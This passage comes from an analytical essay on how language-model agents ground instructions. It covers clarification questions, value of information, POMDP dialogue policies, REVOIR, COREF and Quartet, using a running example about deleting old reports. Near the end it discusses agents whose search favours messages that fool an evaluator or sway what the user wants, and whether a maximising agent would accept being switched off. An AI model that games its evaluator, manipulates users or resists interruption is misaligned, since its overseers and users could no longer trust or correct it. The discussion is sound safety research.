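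Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Fixed rules check the ledger before the agent does anything consequential. When the models could read the full history, adding the ledger and the rules raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 6% to 56% and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 13% to 49%. This is a large improvement, but an agent that gets about half of such pairs wrong still shouldn't be allowed to delete files because it thinks the user agreed to it.

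### Inability, training or product choice

A defender of the grounding reply could object that these studies measure how companies have built their assistants, and that language models might ground well if they were built to. A company may prefer an assistant that answers at once, since a quick answer based on a guess often suits a user better than a question. Poelitz and colleagues mention that Copilot Researcher, a Microsoft tool, begins by asking clarification questions, so products built on language models can ask when their designers want them to. Laban and colleagues also didn't tell their models that the instructions would arrive in pieces, so a model that took the first message for the whole request had some reason to answer it.

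Training may also discourage questions. If raters in preference training, such as RLHF, judge each reply on its own, a question will often look like a failure to answer, because its benefit appears only in later turns. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in one widely used synthetic data set, where 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

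They then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. The first, imitating example conversations, had no clear effect on whether the model's questions and acknowledgements came where a person's would have. The second, preference training, made the match worse the longer it went on. In another set of models, trained on feedback from real people, grounding acts fell by 7% with one method of preference training and by 12% with another.

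The evidence is thinner for clarification questions. They appeared in 0.5% of Mistral's messages before preference training and 0.9% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. The figure for people was about 3%. Mistral's clarification questions were already rare before preference training, so their shortage must have an earlier cause.

Making a model ask more questions is easier than making it ask them at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of messages, compared with 28% for people, but they still often came in the wrong places. In the RIFTS test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% when a separate model decided whether it should ask and prompted it accordingly. Llama could evidently write the questions but needed help deciding when to ask them. Other researchers have since built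 and trained systems to make that decision.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) gives the best evidence that further training can help. After a form of self-training, models recovered between 75% and 100% of the performance they had lost when instructions arrived in pieces. On database queries, one model's score rose from 38.5% to 82.2%. The drop that Laban and colleagues measured is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But these gains don't show that the models learned to ask for missing information. In these tests, the simulated user keeps supplying pieces whether or not the model asks for them, so a model can do well by not committing to an answer too early.

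Product choice is a plausible explanation for presumption, since a company might well want its assistant to ask fewer questions. It is a poor explanation for the other two failures, because a company is unlikely to want an assistant that asks whether it has the right basket and ignores the answer, or one that records its own suggestions as the user's wishes.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests why models lose track of agreements. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-Flash got 16% of the pairs right from the raw history. When the researchers gave it a list of the proposals and stated whether the user had accepted each one, it got 73% right. So the model could usually respect an agreement that someone had pointed out, but it rarely worked out from a long history what the user had agreed to. This looks like a real inability, at least in small models, though larger ones may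 do better.

Several of these studies use human behaviour as the standard, but people sometimes pretend to understand when they should ask. The rate at which volunteers ask questions in an emotional support chat is also a poor guide to how often an agent with access to a company's files should ask. Even if human assistants seek clarification in only one turn out of fifty, the instruction to clear out the old reports could easily be a turn that needs it.

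## Grounding as a decision that maximises expected utility

Whether "Clear out the old reports before the audit" needs a question depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that the speaker would value the possible outcomes like this:

| What the agent does | She wanted deletion | She wanted archiving | She wanted moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Archive | 6 | 10 | 4 |
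| Move | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern is realistic. An archived file that she wanted gone is a small nuisance, and a deleted file that she wanted to keep is a disaster. The agent can now weight each outcome by its belief, which gives deletion, archiving and moving probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Delete:}\quad & 0.45(10) + 0.35(-100) + 0.20(-100) = -50.5\\
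\text{Archive:}\quad & 0.45(6) + 0.35(10) + 0.20(4) = 7.0\\
\text{Move:}\quad & 0.45(5) + 0.35(4) + 0.20(10) = 5.65
\end{aligned}$$

The most probable reading leads to by far the worst act. Archiving is the best thing to do without asking, because it is tolerable whatever she wanted.

If the agent asks her which of the three she wants, and she answers reliably, it can do the right thing every time and earn 10, minus the utility lost by interrupting her. So it should ask if that loss is less than 3, and archive the reports if it is more. Either way, it should not delete them without asking. If archiving and moving kept their relative odds, deleting would be better than archiving only if the probability that she wanted deletion were above 96%. If the loss from asking were only 1, that probability would have to be above 99% for deleting to be better than asking.

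### The value of a question

The figure of 3 is the question's value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. For a question $q$ with possible answers $o$,

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid q)\,\max_a \sum_i P(i \mid u, c, q, o)\,U(a,i) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i P(i \mid u, c)\,U(a,i)$$

The first part is the expected value of the best act after the agent hears the answer, and the second is the value of the best act now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule for language-model agents. The agent subtracts the cost of each candidate question from its value and asks the one with the highest positive result, or acts if no result is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's choice between acting and asking in a similar way, using expected regret, which is how far an act is expected to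 fall short of the best one. The expected regret of archiving the reports is also 3.

Leaving aside the drawbacks of asking, the value of information can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. The value is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the speaker said. By this measure, some of GPT-5.2's confirmation questions in the basket experiment had no value, since it placed the wrong basket even after the director had corrected it.

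The question's value also falls quickly if answers are unreliable. If the speaker is busy and names the wrong option 5% of the time, the question is worth only 1.3. If her error rate rose above about 6%, the agent would do better to archive the reports even when she answered "delete", because the small chance that she had named the wrong option would outweigh the benefit of deleting the files. It would need a second confirmation before deleting anything. This resembles the grounding criterion of Clark and his colleagues, which requires stronger evidence of understanding when more is at stake. Here the stricter standard follows from the −100 in the table.

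### Dialogue as a partially observable decision process

The calculation so far covers one question followed by one act. In a longer conversation, a question may be worth asking only because its answer makes a better question possible.

Engineers often model such conversations as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent makes a move, the state of the world may change, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and move. "Partially observable" means the agent can't see the whole state. In a dialogue, the hidden part is what the user wants, so the agent keeps a belief about it and updates that belief after every utterance. Jason Williams and Steve Young described spoken dialogue systems this way in 2007.

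The best policy satisfies an equation that refers to itself. If $b$ is the current belief and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after making move $a$ and observing $o$, then

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[R(b,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

$V(b)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from now on, and $R(b,a)$ is the immediate reward for a move. Asking a question has a small negative reward, but it leads to a more valuable belief. In the reports example, asking has a value of 10 minus this penalty, which can be compared directly with the value of 7.0 for archiving. Waiting can also be a move.

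This equation usually cannot be solved exactly, because the number of possible conversations grows too quickly. Most systems therefore look only one step ahead, working out what they would do after the next answer.

### Choosing a repair

Traum's table of grounding acts showed which moves a system could make at each point, but not which one it should make. In 2000, Paek and Horvitz's *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* proposed choosing the move with the highest expected utility. They observed that people seem to weigh the trouble of asking for clarification now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Their system, Quartet, makes the same comparison numerically.

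Quartet is named after Clark's four levels of understanding. They concern whether the user is attending to the system (channel), which words she used (signal), what she meant by them (intention), and whether she is engaged in a joint activity with the system (conversation). Quartet gathers evidence about each level, such as where the user is looking, the speech recogniser's confidence score, and how well the sentence parses. It combines this evidence in Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

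The result is a probability that everything was understood and a probability that understanding failed at each of the four levels. These probabilities supply the degrees of grounding that Traum's system lacked. The system then picks the move with the highest expected utility. It can carry out the request, acknowledge it, wait for more information, ask the user to repeat herself, confirm its guess, or combine several repairs.

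Paek and Horvitz used this design to build a prototype receptionist for Microsoft's offices. In one example, a visitor with a friend on the third floor asks whether to call the friend or have the receptionist get him. The speech recogniser garbles the question, and the system calculates that the visitor most probably wants directions, but with a probability of only about one half. A system that acted on the most probable reading would have given him directions he didn't want. Quartet calculates that the problem is most likely at the signal level, so the receptionist says that it may not have heard properly and asks him to repeat himself. Naming the kind of problem also lets him know that he should speak more clearly and needn't explain his errand.

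The same method can also lead a system to do nothing. Another prototype, Presenter, changes slides when a lecturer asks it to. When the lecturer turns to the audience, the microphone still picks up his speech, but the camera shows that he is no longer facing the system. If his words also don't resemble a command, ignoring them has a higher expected utility than acting or asking what he meant.

Presenter's choice also depends on how the conversation has gone. If the user keeps correcting it, the probability of a failure at the intention level rises, and confirming its guesses becomes the best move. After three such turns, a breakdown of the whole conversation is likely enough that troubleshooting has a higher expected utility than confirming. The system may then suggest a different microphone or give up on the task.

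Paek and Horvitz illustrated Quartet with examples like these but did not report how often it succeeded. They built the first networks by hand and suggested obtaining the utilities from users through psychological experiments or by asking them directly. Their work shows that a designer can model the choice of a repair as maximising expected utility, but not that people choose repairs by calculating utilities.

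### Carrying ambiguity forward

An agent doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity before continuing, because the next few turns may clear it up or it may turn out not to matter. *Managing ambiguities across utterances in dialogue* (DeVault and Stone, 2007) describes a system called COREF that can proceed while the user's meaning is still uncertain.

COREF plays a typed version of the matching game that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used with tangrams. COREF and a human partner see the same coloured shapes in different positions, and one partner has to get the other to click on the right shape. When an utterance is ambiguous, COREF creates a separate context for each interpretation, recording the state the game and conversation would be in if that interpretation were correct.

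In one game, COREF asks whether the target is pink. The user says no and adds, "it is brown". The display contains a light brown square and a dark brown diamond, so COREF now has two contexts, each with probability 0.5. It asks, "do you mean dark brown?" Without "dark", the question would have the same ambiguity as the user's remark. The user says "yes", which makes sense only in the context where he meant dark brown, so COREF eliminates the other.

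COREF treats grounding the same way. When one person tells another to add a shape and the other replies "okay", the reply may mean "I understand" or "I've done it". Traum's system would mark the instruction as grounded, whereas COREF keeps both possibilities and can ask whether the partner has added the shape.

To keep up with the conversation, COREF tracks at most three contexts, keeping the most probable ones. After each object is finished, it drops all but the most probable context. DeVault and Stone regard the dropped ambiguities as no longer informative. COREF can also finish an object while several contexts remain, if they all point to the same target. DeVault and Stone compare this to a grounding criterion, since the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the current purpose.

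COREF played with 20 people, mostly undergraduates, who each worked through 29 objects. The pairs got 75.0% of the 580 objects right. For 14.3%, the matcher had added no object when the director moved on; for 7.4%, somebody skipped the object; and for 3.3%, the matcher had chosen the wrong one. COREF had only one possible context for 83.4% of utterances and actions, two for 6.8%, and three for 9.8%. Its limit of three probably hid some cases with more.

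COREF was still uncertain about the context in 13.1% of the correct outcomes, or about 57 objects, so it didn't need to settle on a single reading first in those cases. When COREF did ask a question in an ambiguous context, the number of contexts fell by only about 0.4 on average, partly because the answers could introduce new ambiguities. Failures were more common for objects with a high average number of contexts, although mild uncertainty seemed to do little harm. This doesn't prove that the uncertainty caused the failures, since some objects may have been harder to describe.

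COREF is only a partial example of maximising expected utility. DeVault and Stone wrote its policy by hand, as rules about which moves are acceptable in which states of uncertainty. They left optimising the choice between asking, settling on the most likely interpretation and carrying on to later work. COREF does take an argmax over contexts after each object, which is harmless when the object is finished for good. It would be riskier if the old reports came up again a month later and the agent had kept only its best guess about what the speaker first meant by "clear out".

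### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

Quartet's designers have to build the user's utilities into the system. In an assistance game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent has to learn them from what the person says and does. The person and the agent share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent has a reason to learn it because it will do badly if it gets the reward wrong.

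*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses an assistance game to extend the earlier work on locked doors and coloured gems. The earlier model guessed which gem the human wanted. The new one also chooses how to help, by taking the act with the lowest expected cost across all the goals the human may have. In one problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both of the gems the human might want, so the robot unlocks it without determining which gem the human wants. Across 30 such problems, 97% of the help the model chose was right, compared with 83% for human participants.

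This model never asks a question, because its shortcut for choosing acts gives no credit for what the agent could learn. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, filled that gap in September 2026 with a method called REVOIR. They define a conversational assistance game by six things:

- **States**, $S$: the condition of the outside world together with the conversation so far.
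- **Actions**: the messages that the user and the agent can send, and the things they can do in the world.
- **Transitions**, $T$: how each action changes the state.
- **Intents**, $\Theta$: the things the user may want, described in ordinary language. The true intent, $\theta$, is hidden from the agent.
- **Reward**, $R$: the value of the final result, $G(s,\theta)$, minus the cost of each action along the way. The costs include the effort of reading a question, writing an answer or receiving the wrong kind of help.
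- **Starting probabilities**, $P_0$: how likely each intent and each initial state of the world is.

If the designer also fixes a model of how users respond, the game becomes a POMDP. REVOIR approximates a solution by looking one step ahead. Let $R^{\text{act}}(b)$ be the expected value of acting now, after costs, and let $b'$ be the agent's belief after hearing from the user again. Then, in simplified notation,

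$$\begin{aligned}
V^{\text{act}}(b) &= R^{\text{act}}(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{correction})\big]\\
V^{\text{ask}}(b) &= \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})\big]
\end{aligned}$$

REVOIR asks a question if and only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$. The last term in the first line covers cases where the user rejects what the agent did and corrects it. If acting ends the conversation, that term disappears.

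The correction term matters for the old reports. Suppose the agent archives them at once, and the speaker will notice and say so if she wanted something else. There is a 0.35 probability that archiving was right. If correcting the agent takes her as much effort as answering a question, archiving first is better than asking, because it saves her that effort about a third of the time. Deleting first has no such benefit, since a correction won't bring the files back. By this calculation, the agent should rely on third position repair only when it can undo its mistake.

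REVOIR uses a language model for every part of the calculation. The model generates possible intents, scores how well each fits the conversation, generates candidate questions, simulates how a user with each intent would answer, and estimates how good the resulting action would be. In the question-answering experiments, REVOIR kept five possible intents and compared five questions at a time.

### What REVOIR's experiments found

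One test, CondAmbigQA, consists of questions with several legitimate answers. "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*?" could be about the 1947 film or any of several remakes. A second language model simulates a user who has one meaning in mind, and a third scores the final answer from 0 to 1.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove. The two standards can disagree, as in the example of the old reports. "Do you want them archived?" removes more uncertainty than "Do you want them moved?" (0.93 bits against 0.72) because its answer is harder to predict. But it is worth only 0.75, compared with 1.2 for the question about moving. The agent was going to archive the reports anyway, so a "yes" to archiving would not change what it does, whereas a "yes" to moving would stop it from making a mistake.

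With Llama 3.1 8B, a small and dated model, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that reduced uncertainty peaked at 0.540 and, with a larger word budget, went on to ask nine questions without improving. Answering without asking questions scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. REVOIR's advantage in correctness is small. Its reduction in questions is clearer with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, where the methods based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar scores.

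REVOIR also changed its behaviour when users could correct its answers. At the largest word budget, the Llama version asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, received 1.3 corrections, and scored slightly higher. An ordinary agent that reasoned in words before each move asked more questions in that setting, even though it was told it could rely on corrections.

One result went against the method. Once it had some room to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering immediately than with any of the interactive methods. It tended to list every film and every actor, and the scoring didn't penalise long answers. That strategy is reasonable for a question about films, but the agent with the old reports can't both delete a file and archive it.

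In the other test, ADAPT, the agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. With Llama 3.1 70B and a few examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users like those in the examples and 56.0% of those of new users. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six points. Without the examples, it only matched that agent, but with one eleventh of the questions. This suggests that skipping questions did little harm and that REVOIR's lead over that agent came from the examples.

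The researchers also gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason, without REVOIR's calculation. At settings above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the question as they understand it, rather than to consider whether they have understood it. These were small models, so the finding may not apply to the strongest ones, but it is a reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will lead a model to ask when it should.

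### Training a model to ask

REVOIR does its calculation during the conversation. A company could also train the model so that it learns when to ask, with no explicit belief or utilities during use.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to choose between guessing, giving several answers and asking a question. The reward for a conversation was

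$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{number of questions}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the answer})$$

The prompt stated both penalties, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so that one model could learn to behave differently for a driver listening to a voice assistant and for someone reading at a desk. The model should ask a question when doing so is likely to raise accuracy by more than $\alpha$, which has the same form as the rule for the old reports.

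Berant and colleagues first found the sequence of moves that did best on average across all the meanings of a question, and then picked good examples of that sequence to train on. They didn't simply train on whichever conversation scored highest, because a lucky guess can also earn a high reward and they wanted to avoid teaching the model to guess.

On one set of ambiguous trivia questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when asking carried no penalty and 18% when the penalty was high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same penalties in its prompt but no special training, instead asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. The later Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should, from 34% to 22%. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model earned a higher average reward (54) than the untrained model when made to ask every time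 (45) or never (42).

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about pictures. They removed up to 15 details from each of a set of very detailed photograph descriptions and rewrote what was left as a short request. The model then questioned a simulated user with access to the full description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it had recovered by the end.

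When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask anything, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. The improvement carried over to a study in which 76 participants tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it. The trained model's pictures were closer to the original than the untrained model's. Participants also finished sooner with the trained model, answering an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, although each question was about 21 words longer.

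The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose, it asked too few, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when it had to ask a fixed number. This isn't surprising, because it never had to make that choice during training.

CollabLLM, which Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to whole conversations. Pranav and colleagues describe work of this kind as simulating how a conversation would continue and rewarding the model for success at the task, efficiency and keeping the user engaged. Because such a reward depends on later turns, it could offset the bias against asking questions that ordinary preference training may create.

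### What these designs assume

All of these systems work better than one that acts on its first reading, but they rely on similar assumptions about the user.

They assume that she already has a definite intent and keeps it throughout the conversation. In REVOIR's game, the intent is set before anyone speaks. The simulated users in the training experiments answer from a fixed meaning or description. Pranav and colleagues point out that even their human participants had a stable target, since they could look at the photograph whenever they liked, and that people who delegate real tasks may have uncertain or changing preferences. The value of 3 for the question about the old reports also depends on this assumption, because it treats the speaker's answer as revealing a wish she already had.

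They also need a list of candidates that includes the right one, or training data built from such a list. DeVault and Stone say their model works best when the speaker's true intention is always among the interpretations the hearer has found. If COREF finds none, it says "umm". REVOIR is more flexible, because its language model can propose new intents after each answer. If the speaker replies, "No, just the drafts we've replaced", it can add that reading. But it can't account for this when deciding whether to ask, because it simulates answers only from users whose intents are already on its list. If all five of its candidates favour the same act, it will calculate that a question has no value, even though the speaker might have answered with a sixth intent.

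Finally, these systems depend on a model of how users behave. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a wrong model by having the simulated user brush off a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did about as well as the best alternative or better. However, such replies don't mislead the agent the way a "yes" from a user who hasn't read the question does. The simulated users were also imperfect stand-ins for people. Human judges reviewed 18 final answers that the simulated user had rejected and agreed with only 8 of the rejections.

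Most of these models also omit part of grounding. Stone and Lascarides note in *Coherence and Rationality in Grounding* that researchers on spoken dialogue systems usually model whether the system understands the user, but not whether the user understands the system. The grounding criterion requires both parties to believe that the hearer has understood. If the agent says "I'll archive them" and the speaker says "Fine", an agent that tracks only her intent will become more confident that she wants the reports archived. But she may think that archived files stay in the shared folder, where the auditors can open them, and the agent does not represent that possibility.

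## Whether the critique of maximisation returns with the dialogue policy

REVOIR never settles on a most probable reading of "Clear out the old reports before the audit", but it does take a maximum when it chooses between asking and acting. A critic of maximisation can therefore accept everything the grounding reply claims about readings and still object. The counter-reply has three premises:

1. An interactive interpreter chooses its moves (asking, acting, confirming, waiting) by a dialogue policy.
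2. The policy does what scores highest, or training selected it for scoring highest.
3. What is wrong with maximising over readings is also wrong with maximising over policies.

If all three are true, grounding only moves the maximisation somewhere else.

The first premise is hard to deny. An agent that hears the instruction and does nothing for an hour has still made a move, and whatever led it to wait is part of its policy. But having a policy in this sense doesn't imply calculation. Loes the receptionist had one when she reached for the calendar on her desk, and it doesn't follow that she calculated anything.

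### Three meanings of "maximises"

The second premise is ambiguous, because people can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation whenever an instruction has an odd number of words and otherwise acts at once. It would act at once on the instruction about the reports, which has eight words. If each move the agent makes scores 1 and every move it doesn't make scores 0, the agent always gets the highest score available.

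Decision theorists have proved a more demanding version of this point. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C, the agent chooses as if it were maximising some utility function. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the axioms don't restrict which outcomes get high utility, so an AI system could obey all of them and still kill everyone. For the same reason, describing an agent as a utility maximiser doesn't show whether it ignores ambiguity. Somebody works out the utility function afterwards from the agent's behaviour, so the function did not cause the agent to ignore anything.

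Maximisation can also refer to how a policy is trained. Berant and colleagues' model asks when it does because training favoured conversations with high rewards. This matters because a policy is likely to neglect whatever its reward left out. But training may not reach the maximum reward. The model that Pranav and colleagues trained to ask about pictures did worse when it had to decide when to stop.

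On the third meaning, the agent computes a maximum when it acts, as REVOIR and Quartet do. It is unclear whether language models do this on their own. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for evidence inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in mazes written as text. It did about equally well when they rotated or reflected the mazes, and it always fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Maximising progress to the goal doesn't explain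 this. Maximising a score that includes a small bonus for keys would, but anyone can add such a bonus after seeing the result.

Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map and several planned moves from the model's internal activity. This is evidence that the model represents the goal and plans ahead, but not that it compares all the routes and takes the best. They argue that behaviour alone can't establish an agent's goal, partly because an agent may fail through lack of skill.

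| System | Describable as a maximiser | Selected by maximisation in training | Computes a maximum when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COREF | Yes | No, its designers wrote the rules | Only when it drops contexts |
| REVOIR | Yes | Only the language model inside it | Yes, looking one step ahead |
| Berant and colleagues' model | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| An ordinary chat assistant | Yes | Yes, often on single replies | Unknown |

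The second premise is therefore trivially true in the first sense, true of most current assistants in the second, and known to be true of only a few systems in the third. The third premise is easiest to test on an agent that computes a maximum.

### What a maximising policy keeps

Suppose that the speaker wants the reports either deleted or archived, and that $p$ is the probability that she wants them archived. If the outcomes have the same values as before, $c$ is the utility lost by interrupting her, and she answers reliably, then

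$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Delete:}\quad & 10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p\\
\text{Archive:}\quad & 6(1-p) + 10p = 6 + 4p\\
\text{Ask:}\quad & 10 - c
\end{aligned}$$

Let $p$ be 0.05 and $c$ be 1. Deleting is then worth 4.5, archiving 6.2 and asking 9. An interpreter that keeps only the most probable reading deletes the reports. The maximising policy asks, although 19 times out of 20 the speaker will reply that she does want them deleted. It gives up one unit of utility every time to allow for a reading that is usually wrong, so the complaint that maximisation loses rival readings does not apply to it.

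The complaint about the margin also fails. If the probability that the speaker meant deletion rises from 0.95 to 0.995, the policy changes from asking to deleting, while the point estimate stays the same. Like the point estimate, the policy's choice can flip after a small change in the belief, but it flips where the two moves have equal expected utility, so a slight error there loses little utility on average.

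Sarma's complaint about a single scale also applies to the dialogue policy, as does Wang's point about speakers who have not decided how to trade one value against another. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar objection to assistance games, in which the agent is unsure which utility function the person has but assumes that she has one.

Maximising doesn't strictly require a single scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, for agents with a richer structure. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. An agent could rank the safety of records above any saving of time, but it would then have to ask whenever $p$ was above zero, which in practice means before every deletion.

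### Readings too unlikely to ask about

Asking is better than deleting when $10 - c > 10 - 110p$, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{c}{110}$$

If $c$ is 1, the agent overrides any reading with a probability below about 0.9% without asking. At $p = 0.005$, for example, deleting is worth 9.45 and asking is worth 9. Over a thousand such instructions, the agent would delete the files of about five people who wanted to keep them. It gave their reading the correct probability, but the result for them is the same as if it had never considered that reading.

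The formula holds while $c$ is below about 3.9. Above that, asking is never the best move, so the agent deletes the reports if $p$ is below about 3.5% and archives them otherwise.

The agent needs some such threshold, because an assistant that asked about every one-in-two-hundred possibility would be unbearable. But both parties have to believe they have met the grounding criterion, whereas the agent calculates $c/110$ alone. A company that wants fewer interruptions could raise $c$ from 1 to 2. The agent would then override readings up to twice as probable as before, and its users would have no obvious way to notice.

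The agent also needs to estimate probabilities very accurately. If the true probability is 2% and it estimates 0.5%, it deletes the reports when it should have asked. Few agents that interpret free-form instructions are likely to be that accurate.

### Readings missing from the list

An agent can apply this threshold only to readings it has thought of. A reading it has missed has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so no evidence can raise the probability above zero.

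Suppose the speaker wants to delete only the drafts that newer versions have replaced, but the agent has considered only deleting all the reports or archiving them all. It asks, "Delete or archive?" She is thinking of the drafts, so she says "Delete." Her answer makes the agent more confident in a wrong reading. It is now almost certain that she wants every report deleted, and it calculates that a second question would be worth nothing.

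A designer could reserve some probability, $q$, for "something else". If deletion would be just as bad in that case, the agent asks whenever $p + q$ is above $c/110$, so reserving 1% would make it ask when $c$ is 1. But it's hard to know how to update $q$, because "something else" doesn't predict any particular words, so her answers are poor evidence for or against it. If $q$ stays at 1% whatever she says, the agent will never stop asking.

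*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which a robot uses a person's orders to estimate how much she cares about various features of the outcome. It then does what is best according to that estimate, even if she ordered something else. The robot obeyed less often than it should have when its model left out features that mattered to her, and more often when its model included irrelevant ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots the more complex model if in doubt.

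The grounding reply is strongest here, because a speaker can supply a reading the agent lacked. But the agent has to give her a chance to see the mistake. "I'll delete every report from before 2024, all right?" would probably have prompted her to mention the drafts, which "Delete or archive?" didn't. The agent's calculation gives it no reason to prefer the first question, since both distinguish equally well between the two readings on its list.

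### Errors in the score

The score can also leave out something of value. Neth's discussion of proxies, which builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, gives an example with two things of value, happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$). The true value is $x + y$, and limited resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If somebody measures and maximises only happiness, beauty falls to zero and happiness rises to about 4.25, which is also the total. Anyone who began with 3 of each (a total of 6) loses value, while anyone who began with 2 of each (a total of 4) gains slightly.

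Under the model's assumptions, a process that converges on the maximum measured score pushes everything unmeasured to its lowest possible level. If anything unmeasured were above that level, the process could still raise the score by taking resources from it. The theorem concerns the long run, and the second starting point shows that the outcome isn't always worse than doing nothing.

A dialogue has limited resources too, since every sentence takes up the user's time. Berant and colleagues' reward counts accuracy, questions and words, but not whether the user understands what the agent is about to do. An agent that maximised this reward would explain what it meant by "archive" only if the explanation improved its accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra words.

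A score may also be wrong for particular moves, and a search for the highest score tends to select moves that are scored too high. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. Suppose an agent compares equally good messages and estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of five messages will seem about 1.2 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a thousand about 3.2 points better.

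Some AI safety researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build agents that aim to find the plan an evaluator rates highest. A large enough set of plans will contain some that fool the evaluator, and a powerful search will select them over plans that are actually good. Someone who considers three plans and picks the most promising has the same problem, but only mildly.

This problem gets worse when maximisation is over policies rather than readings. A search over three readings has little to exploit, but an agent can send an almost unlimited variety of messages over a long conversation. Suppose the agent scores a point whenever a simulated user accepts its proposal. "I'll get those sorted out before the audit, all right?" would probably get a "yes" from users who wanted deletion, archiving or moving, so it could score better than an honest question that risked a "no". A message could also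 score well by changing what the user wants.

One remedy is for the agent to lower its high estimates in proportion to how unreliable they are. This works if it knows how large its errors can be, but a wide search will also find plans whose errors it has underestimated. Another reply is that a sensible agent would foresee that searching every possible plan leads to bad results, and would search differently. That is plausible if the agent's aim is to handle the files as the speaker wants and the score is only a guide. If its aim is a high score, it has no reason to avoid plans that the evaluator overrates.

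REVOIR looks one step ahead and compares about five questions, so it is closer to the mild case. A model trained on thousands of conversations with a simulated user is at greater risk, because training is a long search for whatever that user rewards.

### The off-switch game

Sarma also complained that an argmax contains no interrupt. If the agent is about to delete the reports and the speaker says "Stop", a maximiser stops only if stopping scores higher than continuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* when stopping would score higher.

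In their game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$ and the robot doesn't, but it wants whatever is best for her. It can act without giving her a say, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets it go ahead. The advantage of waiting is

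$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

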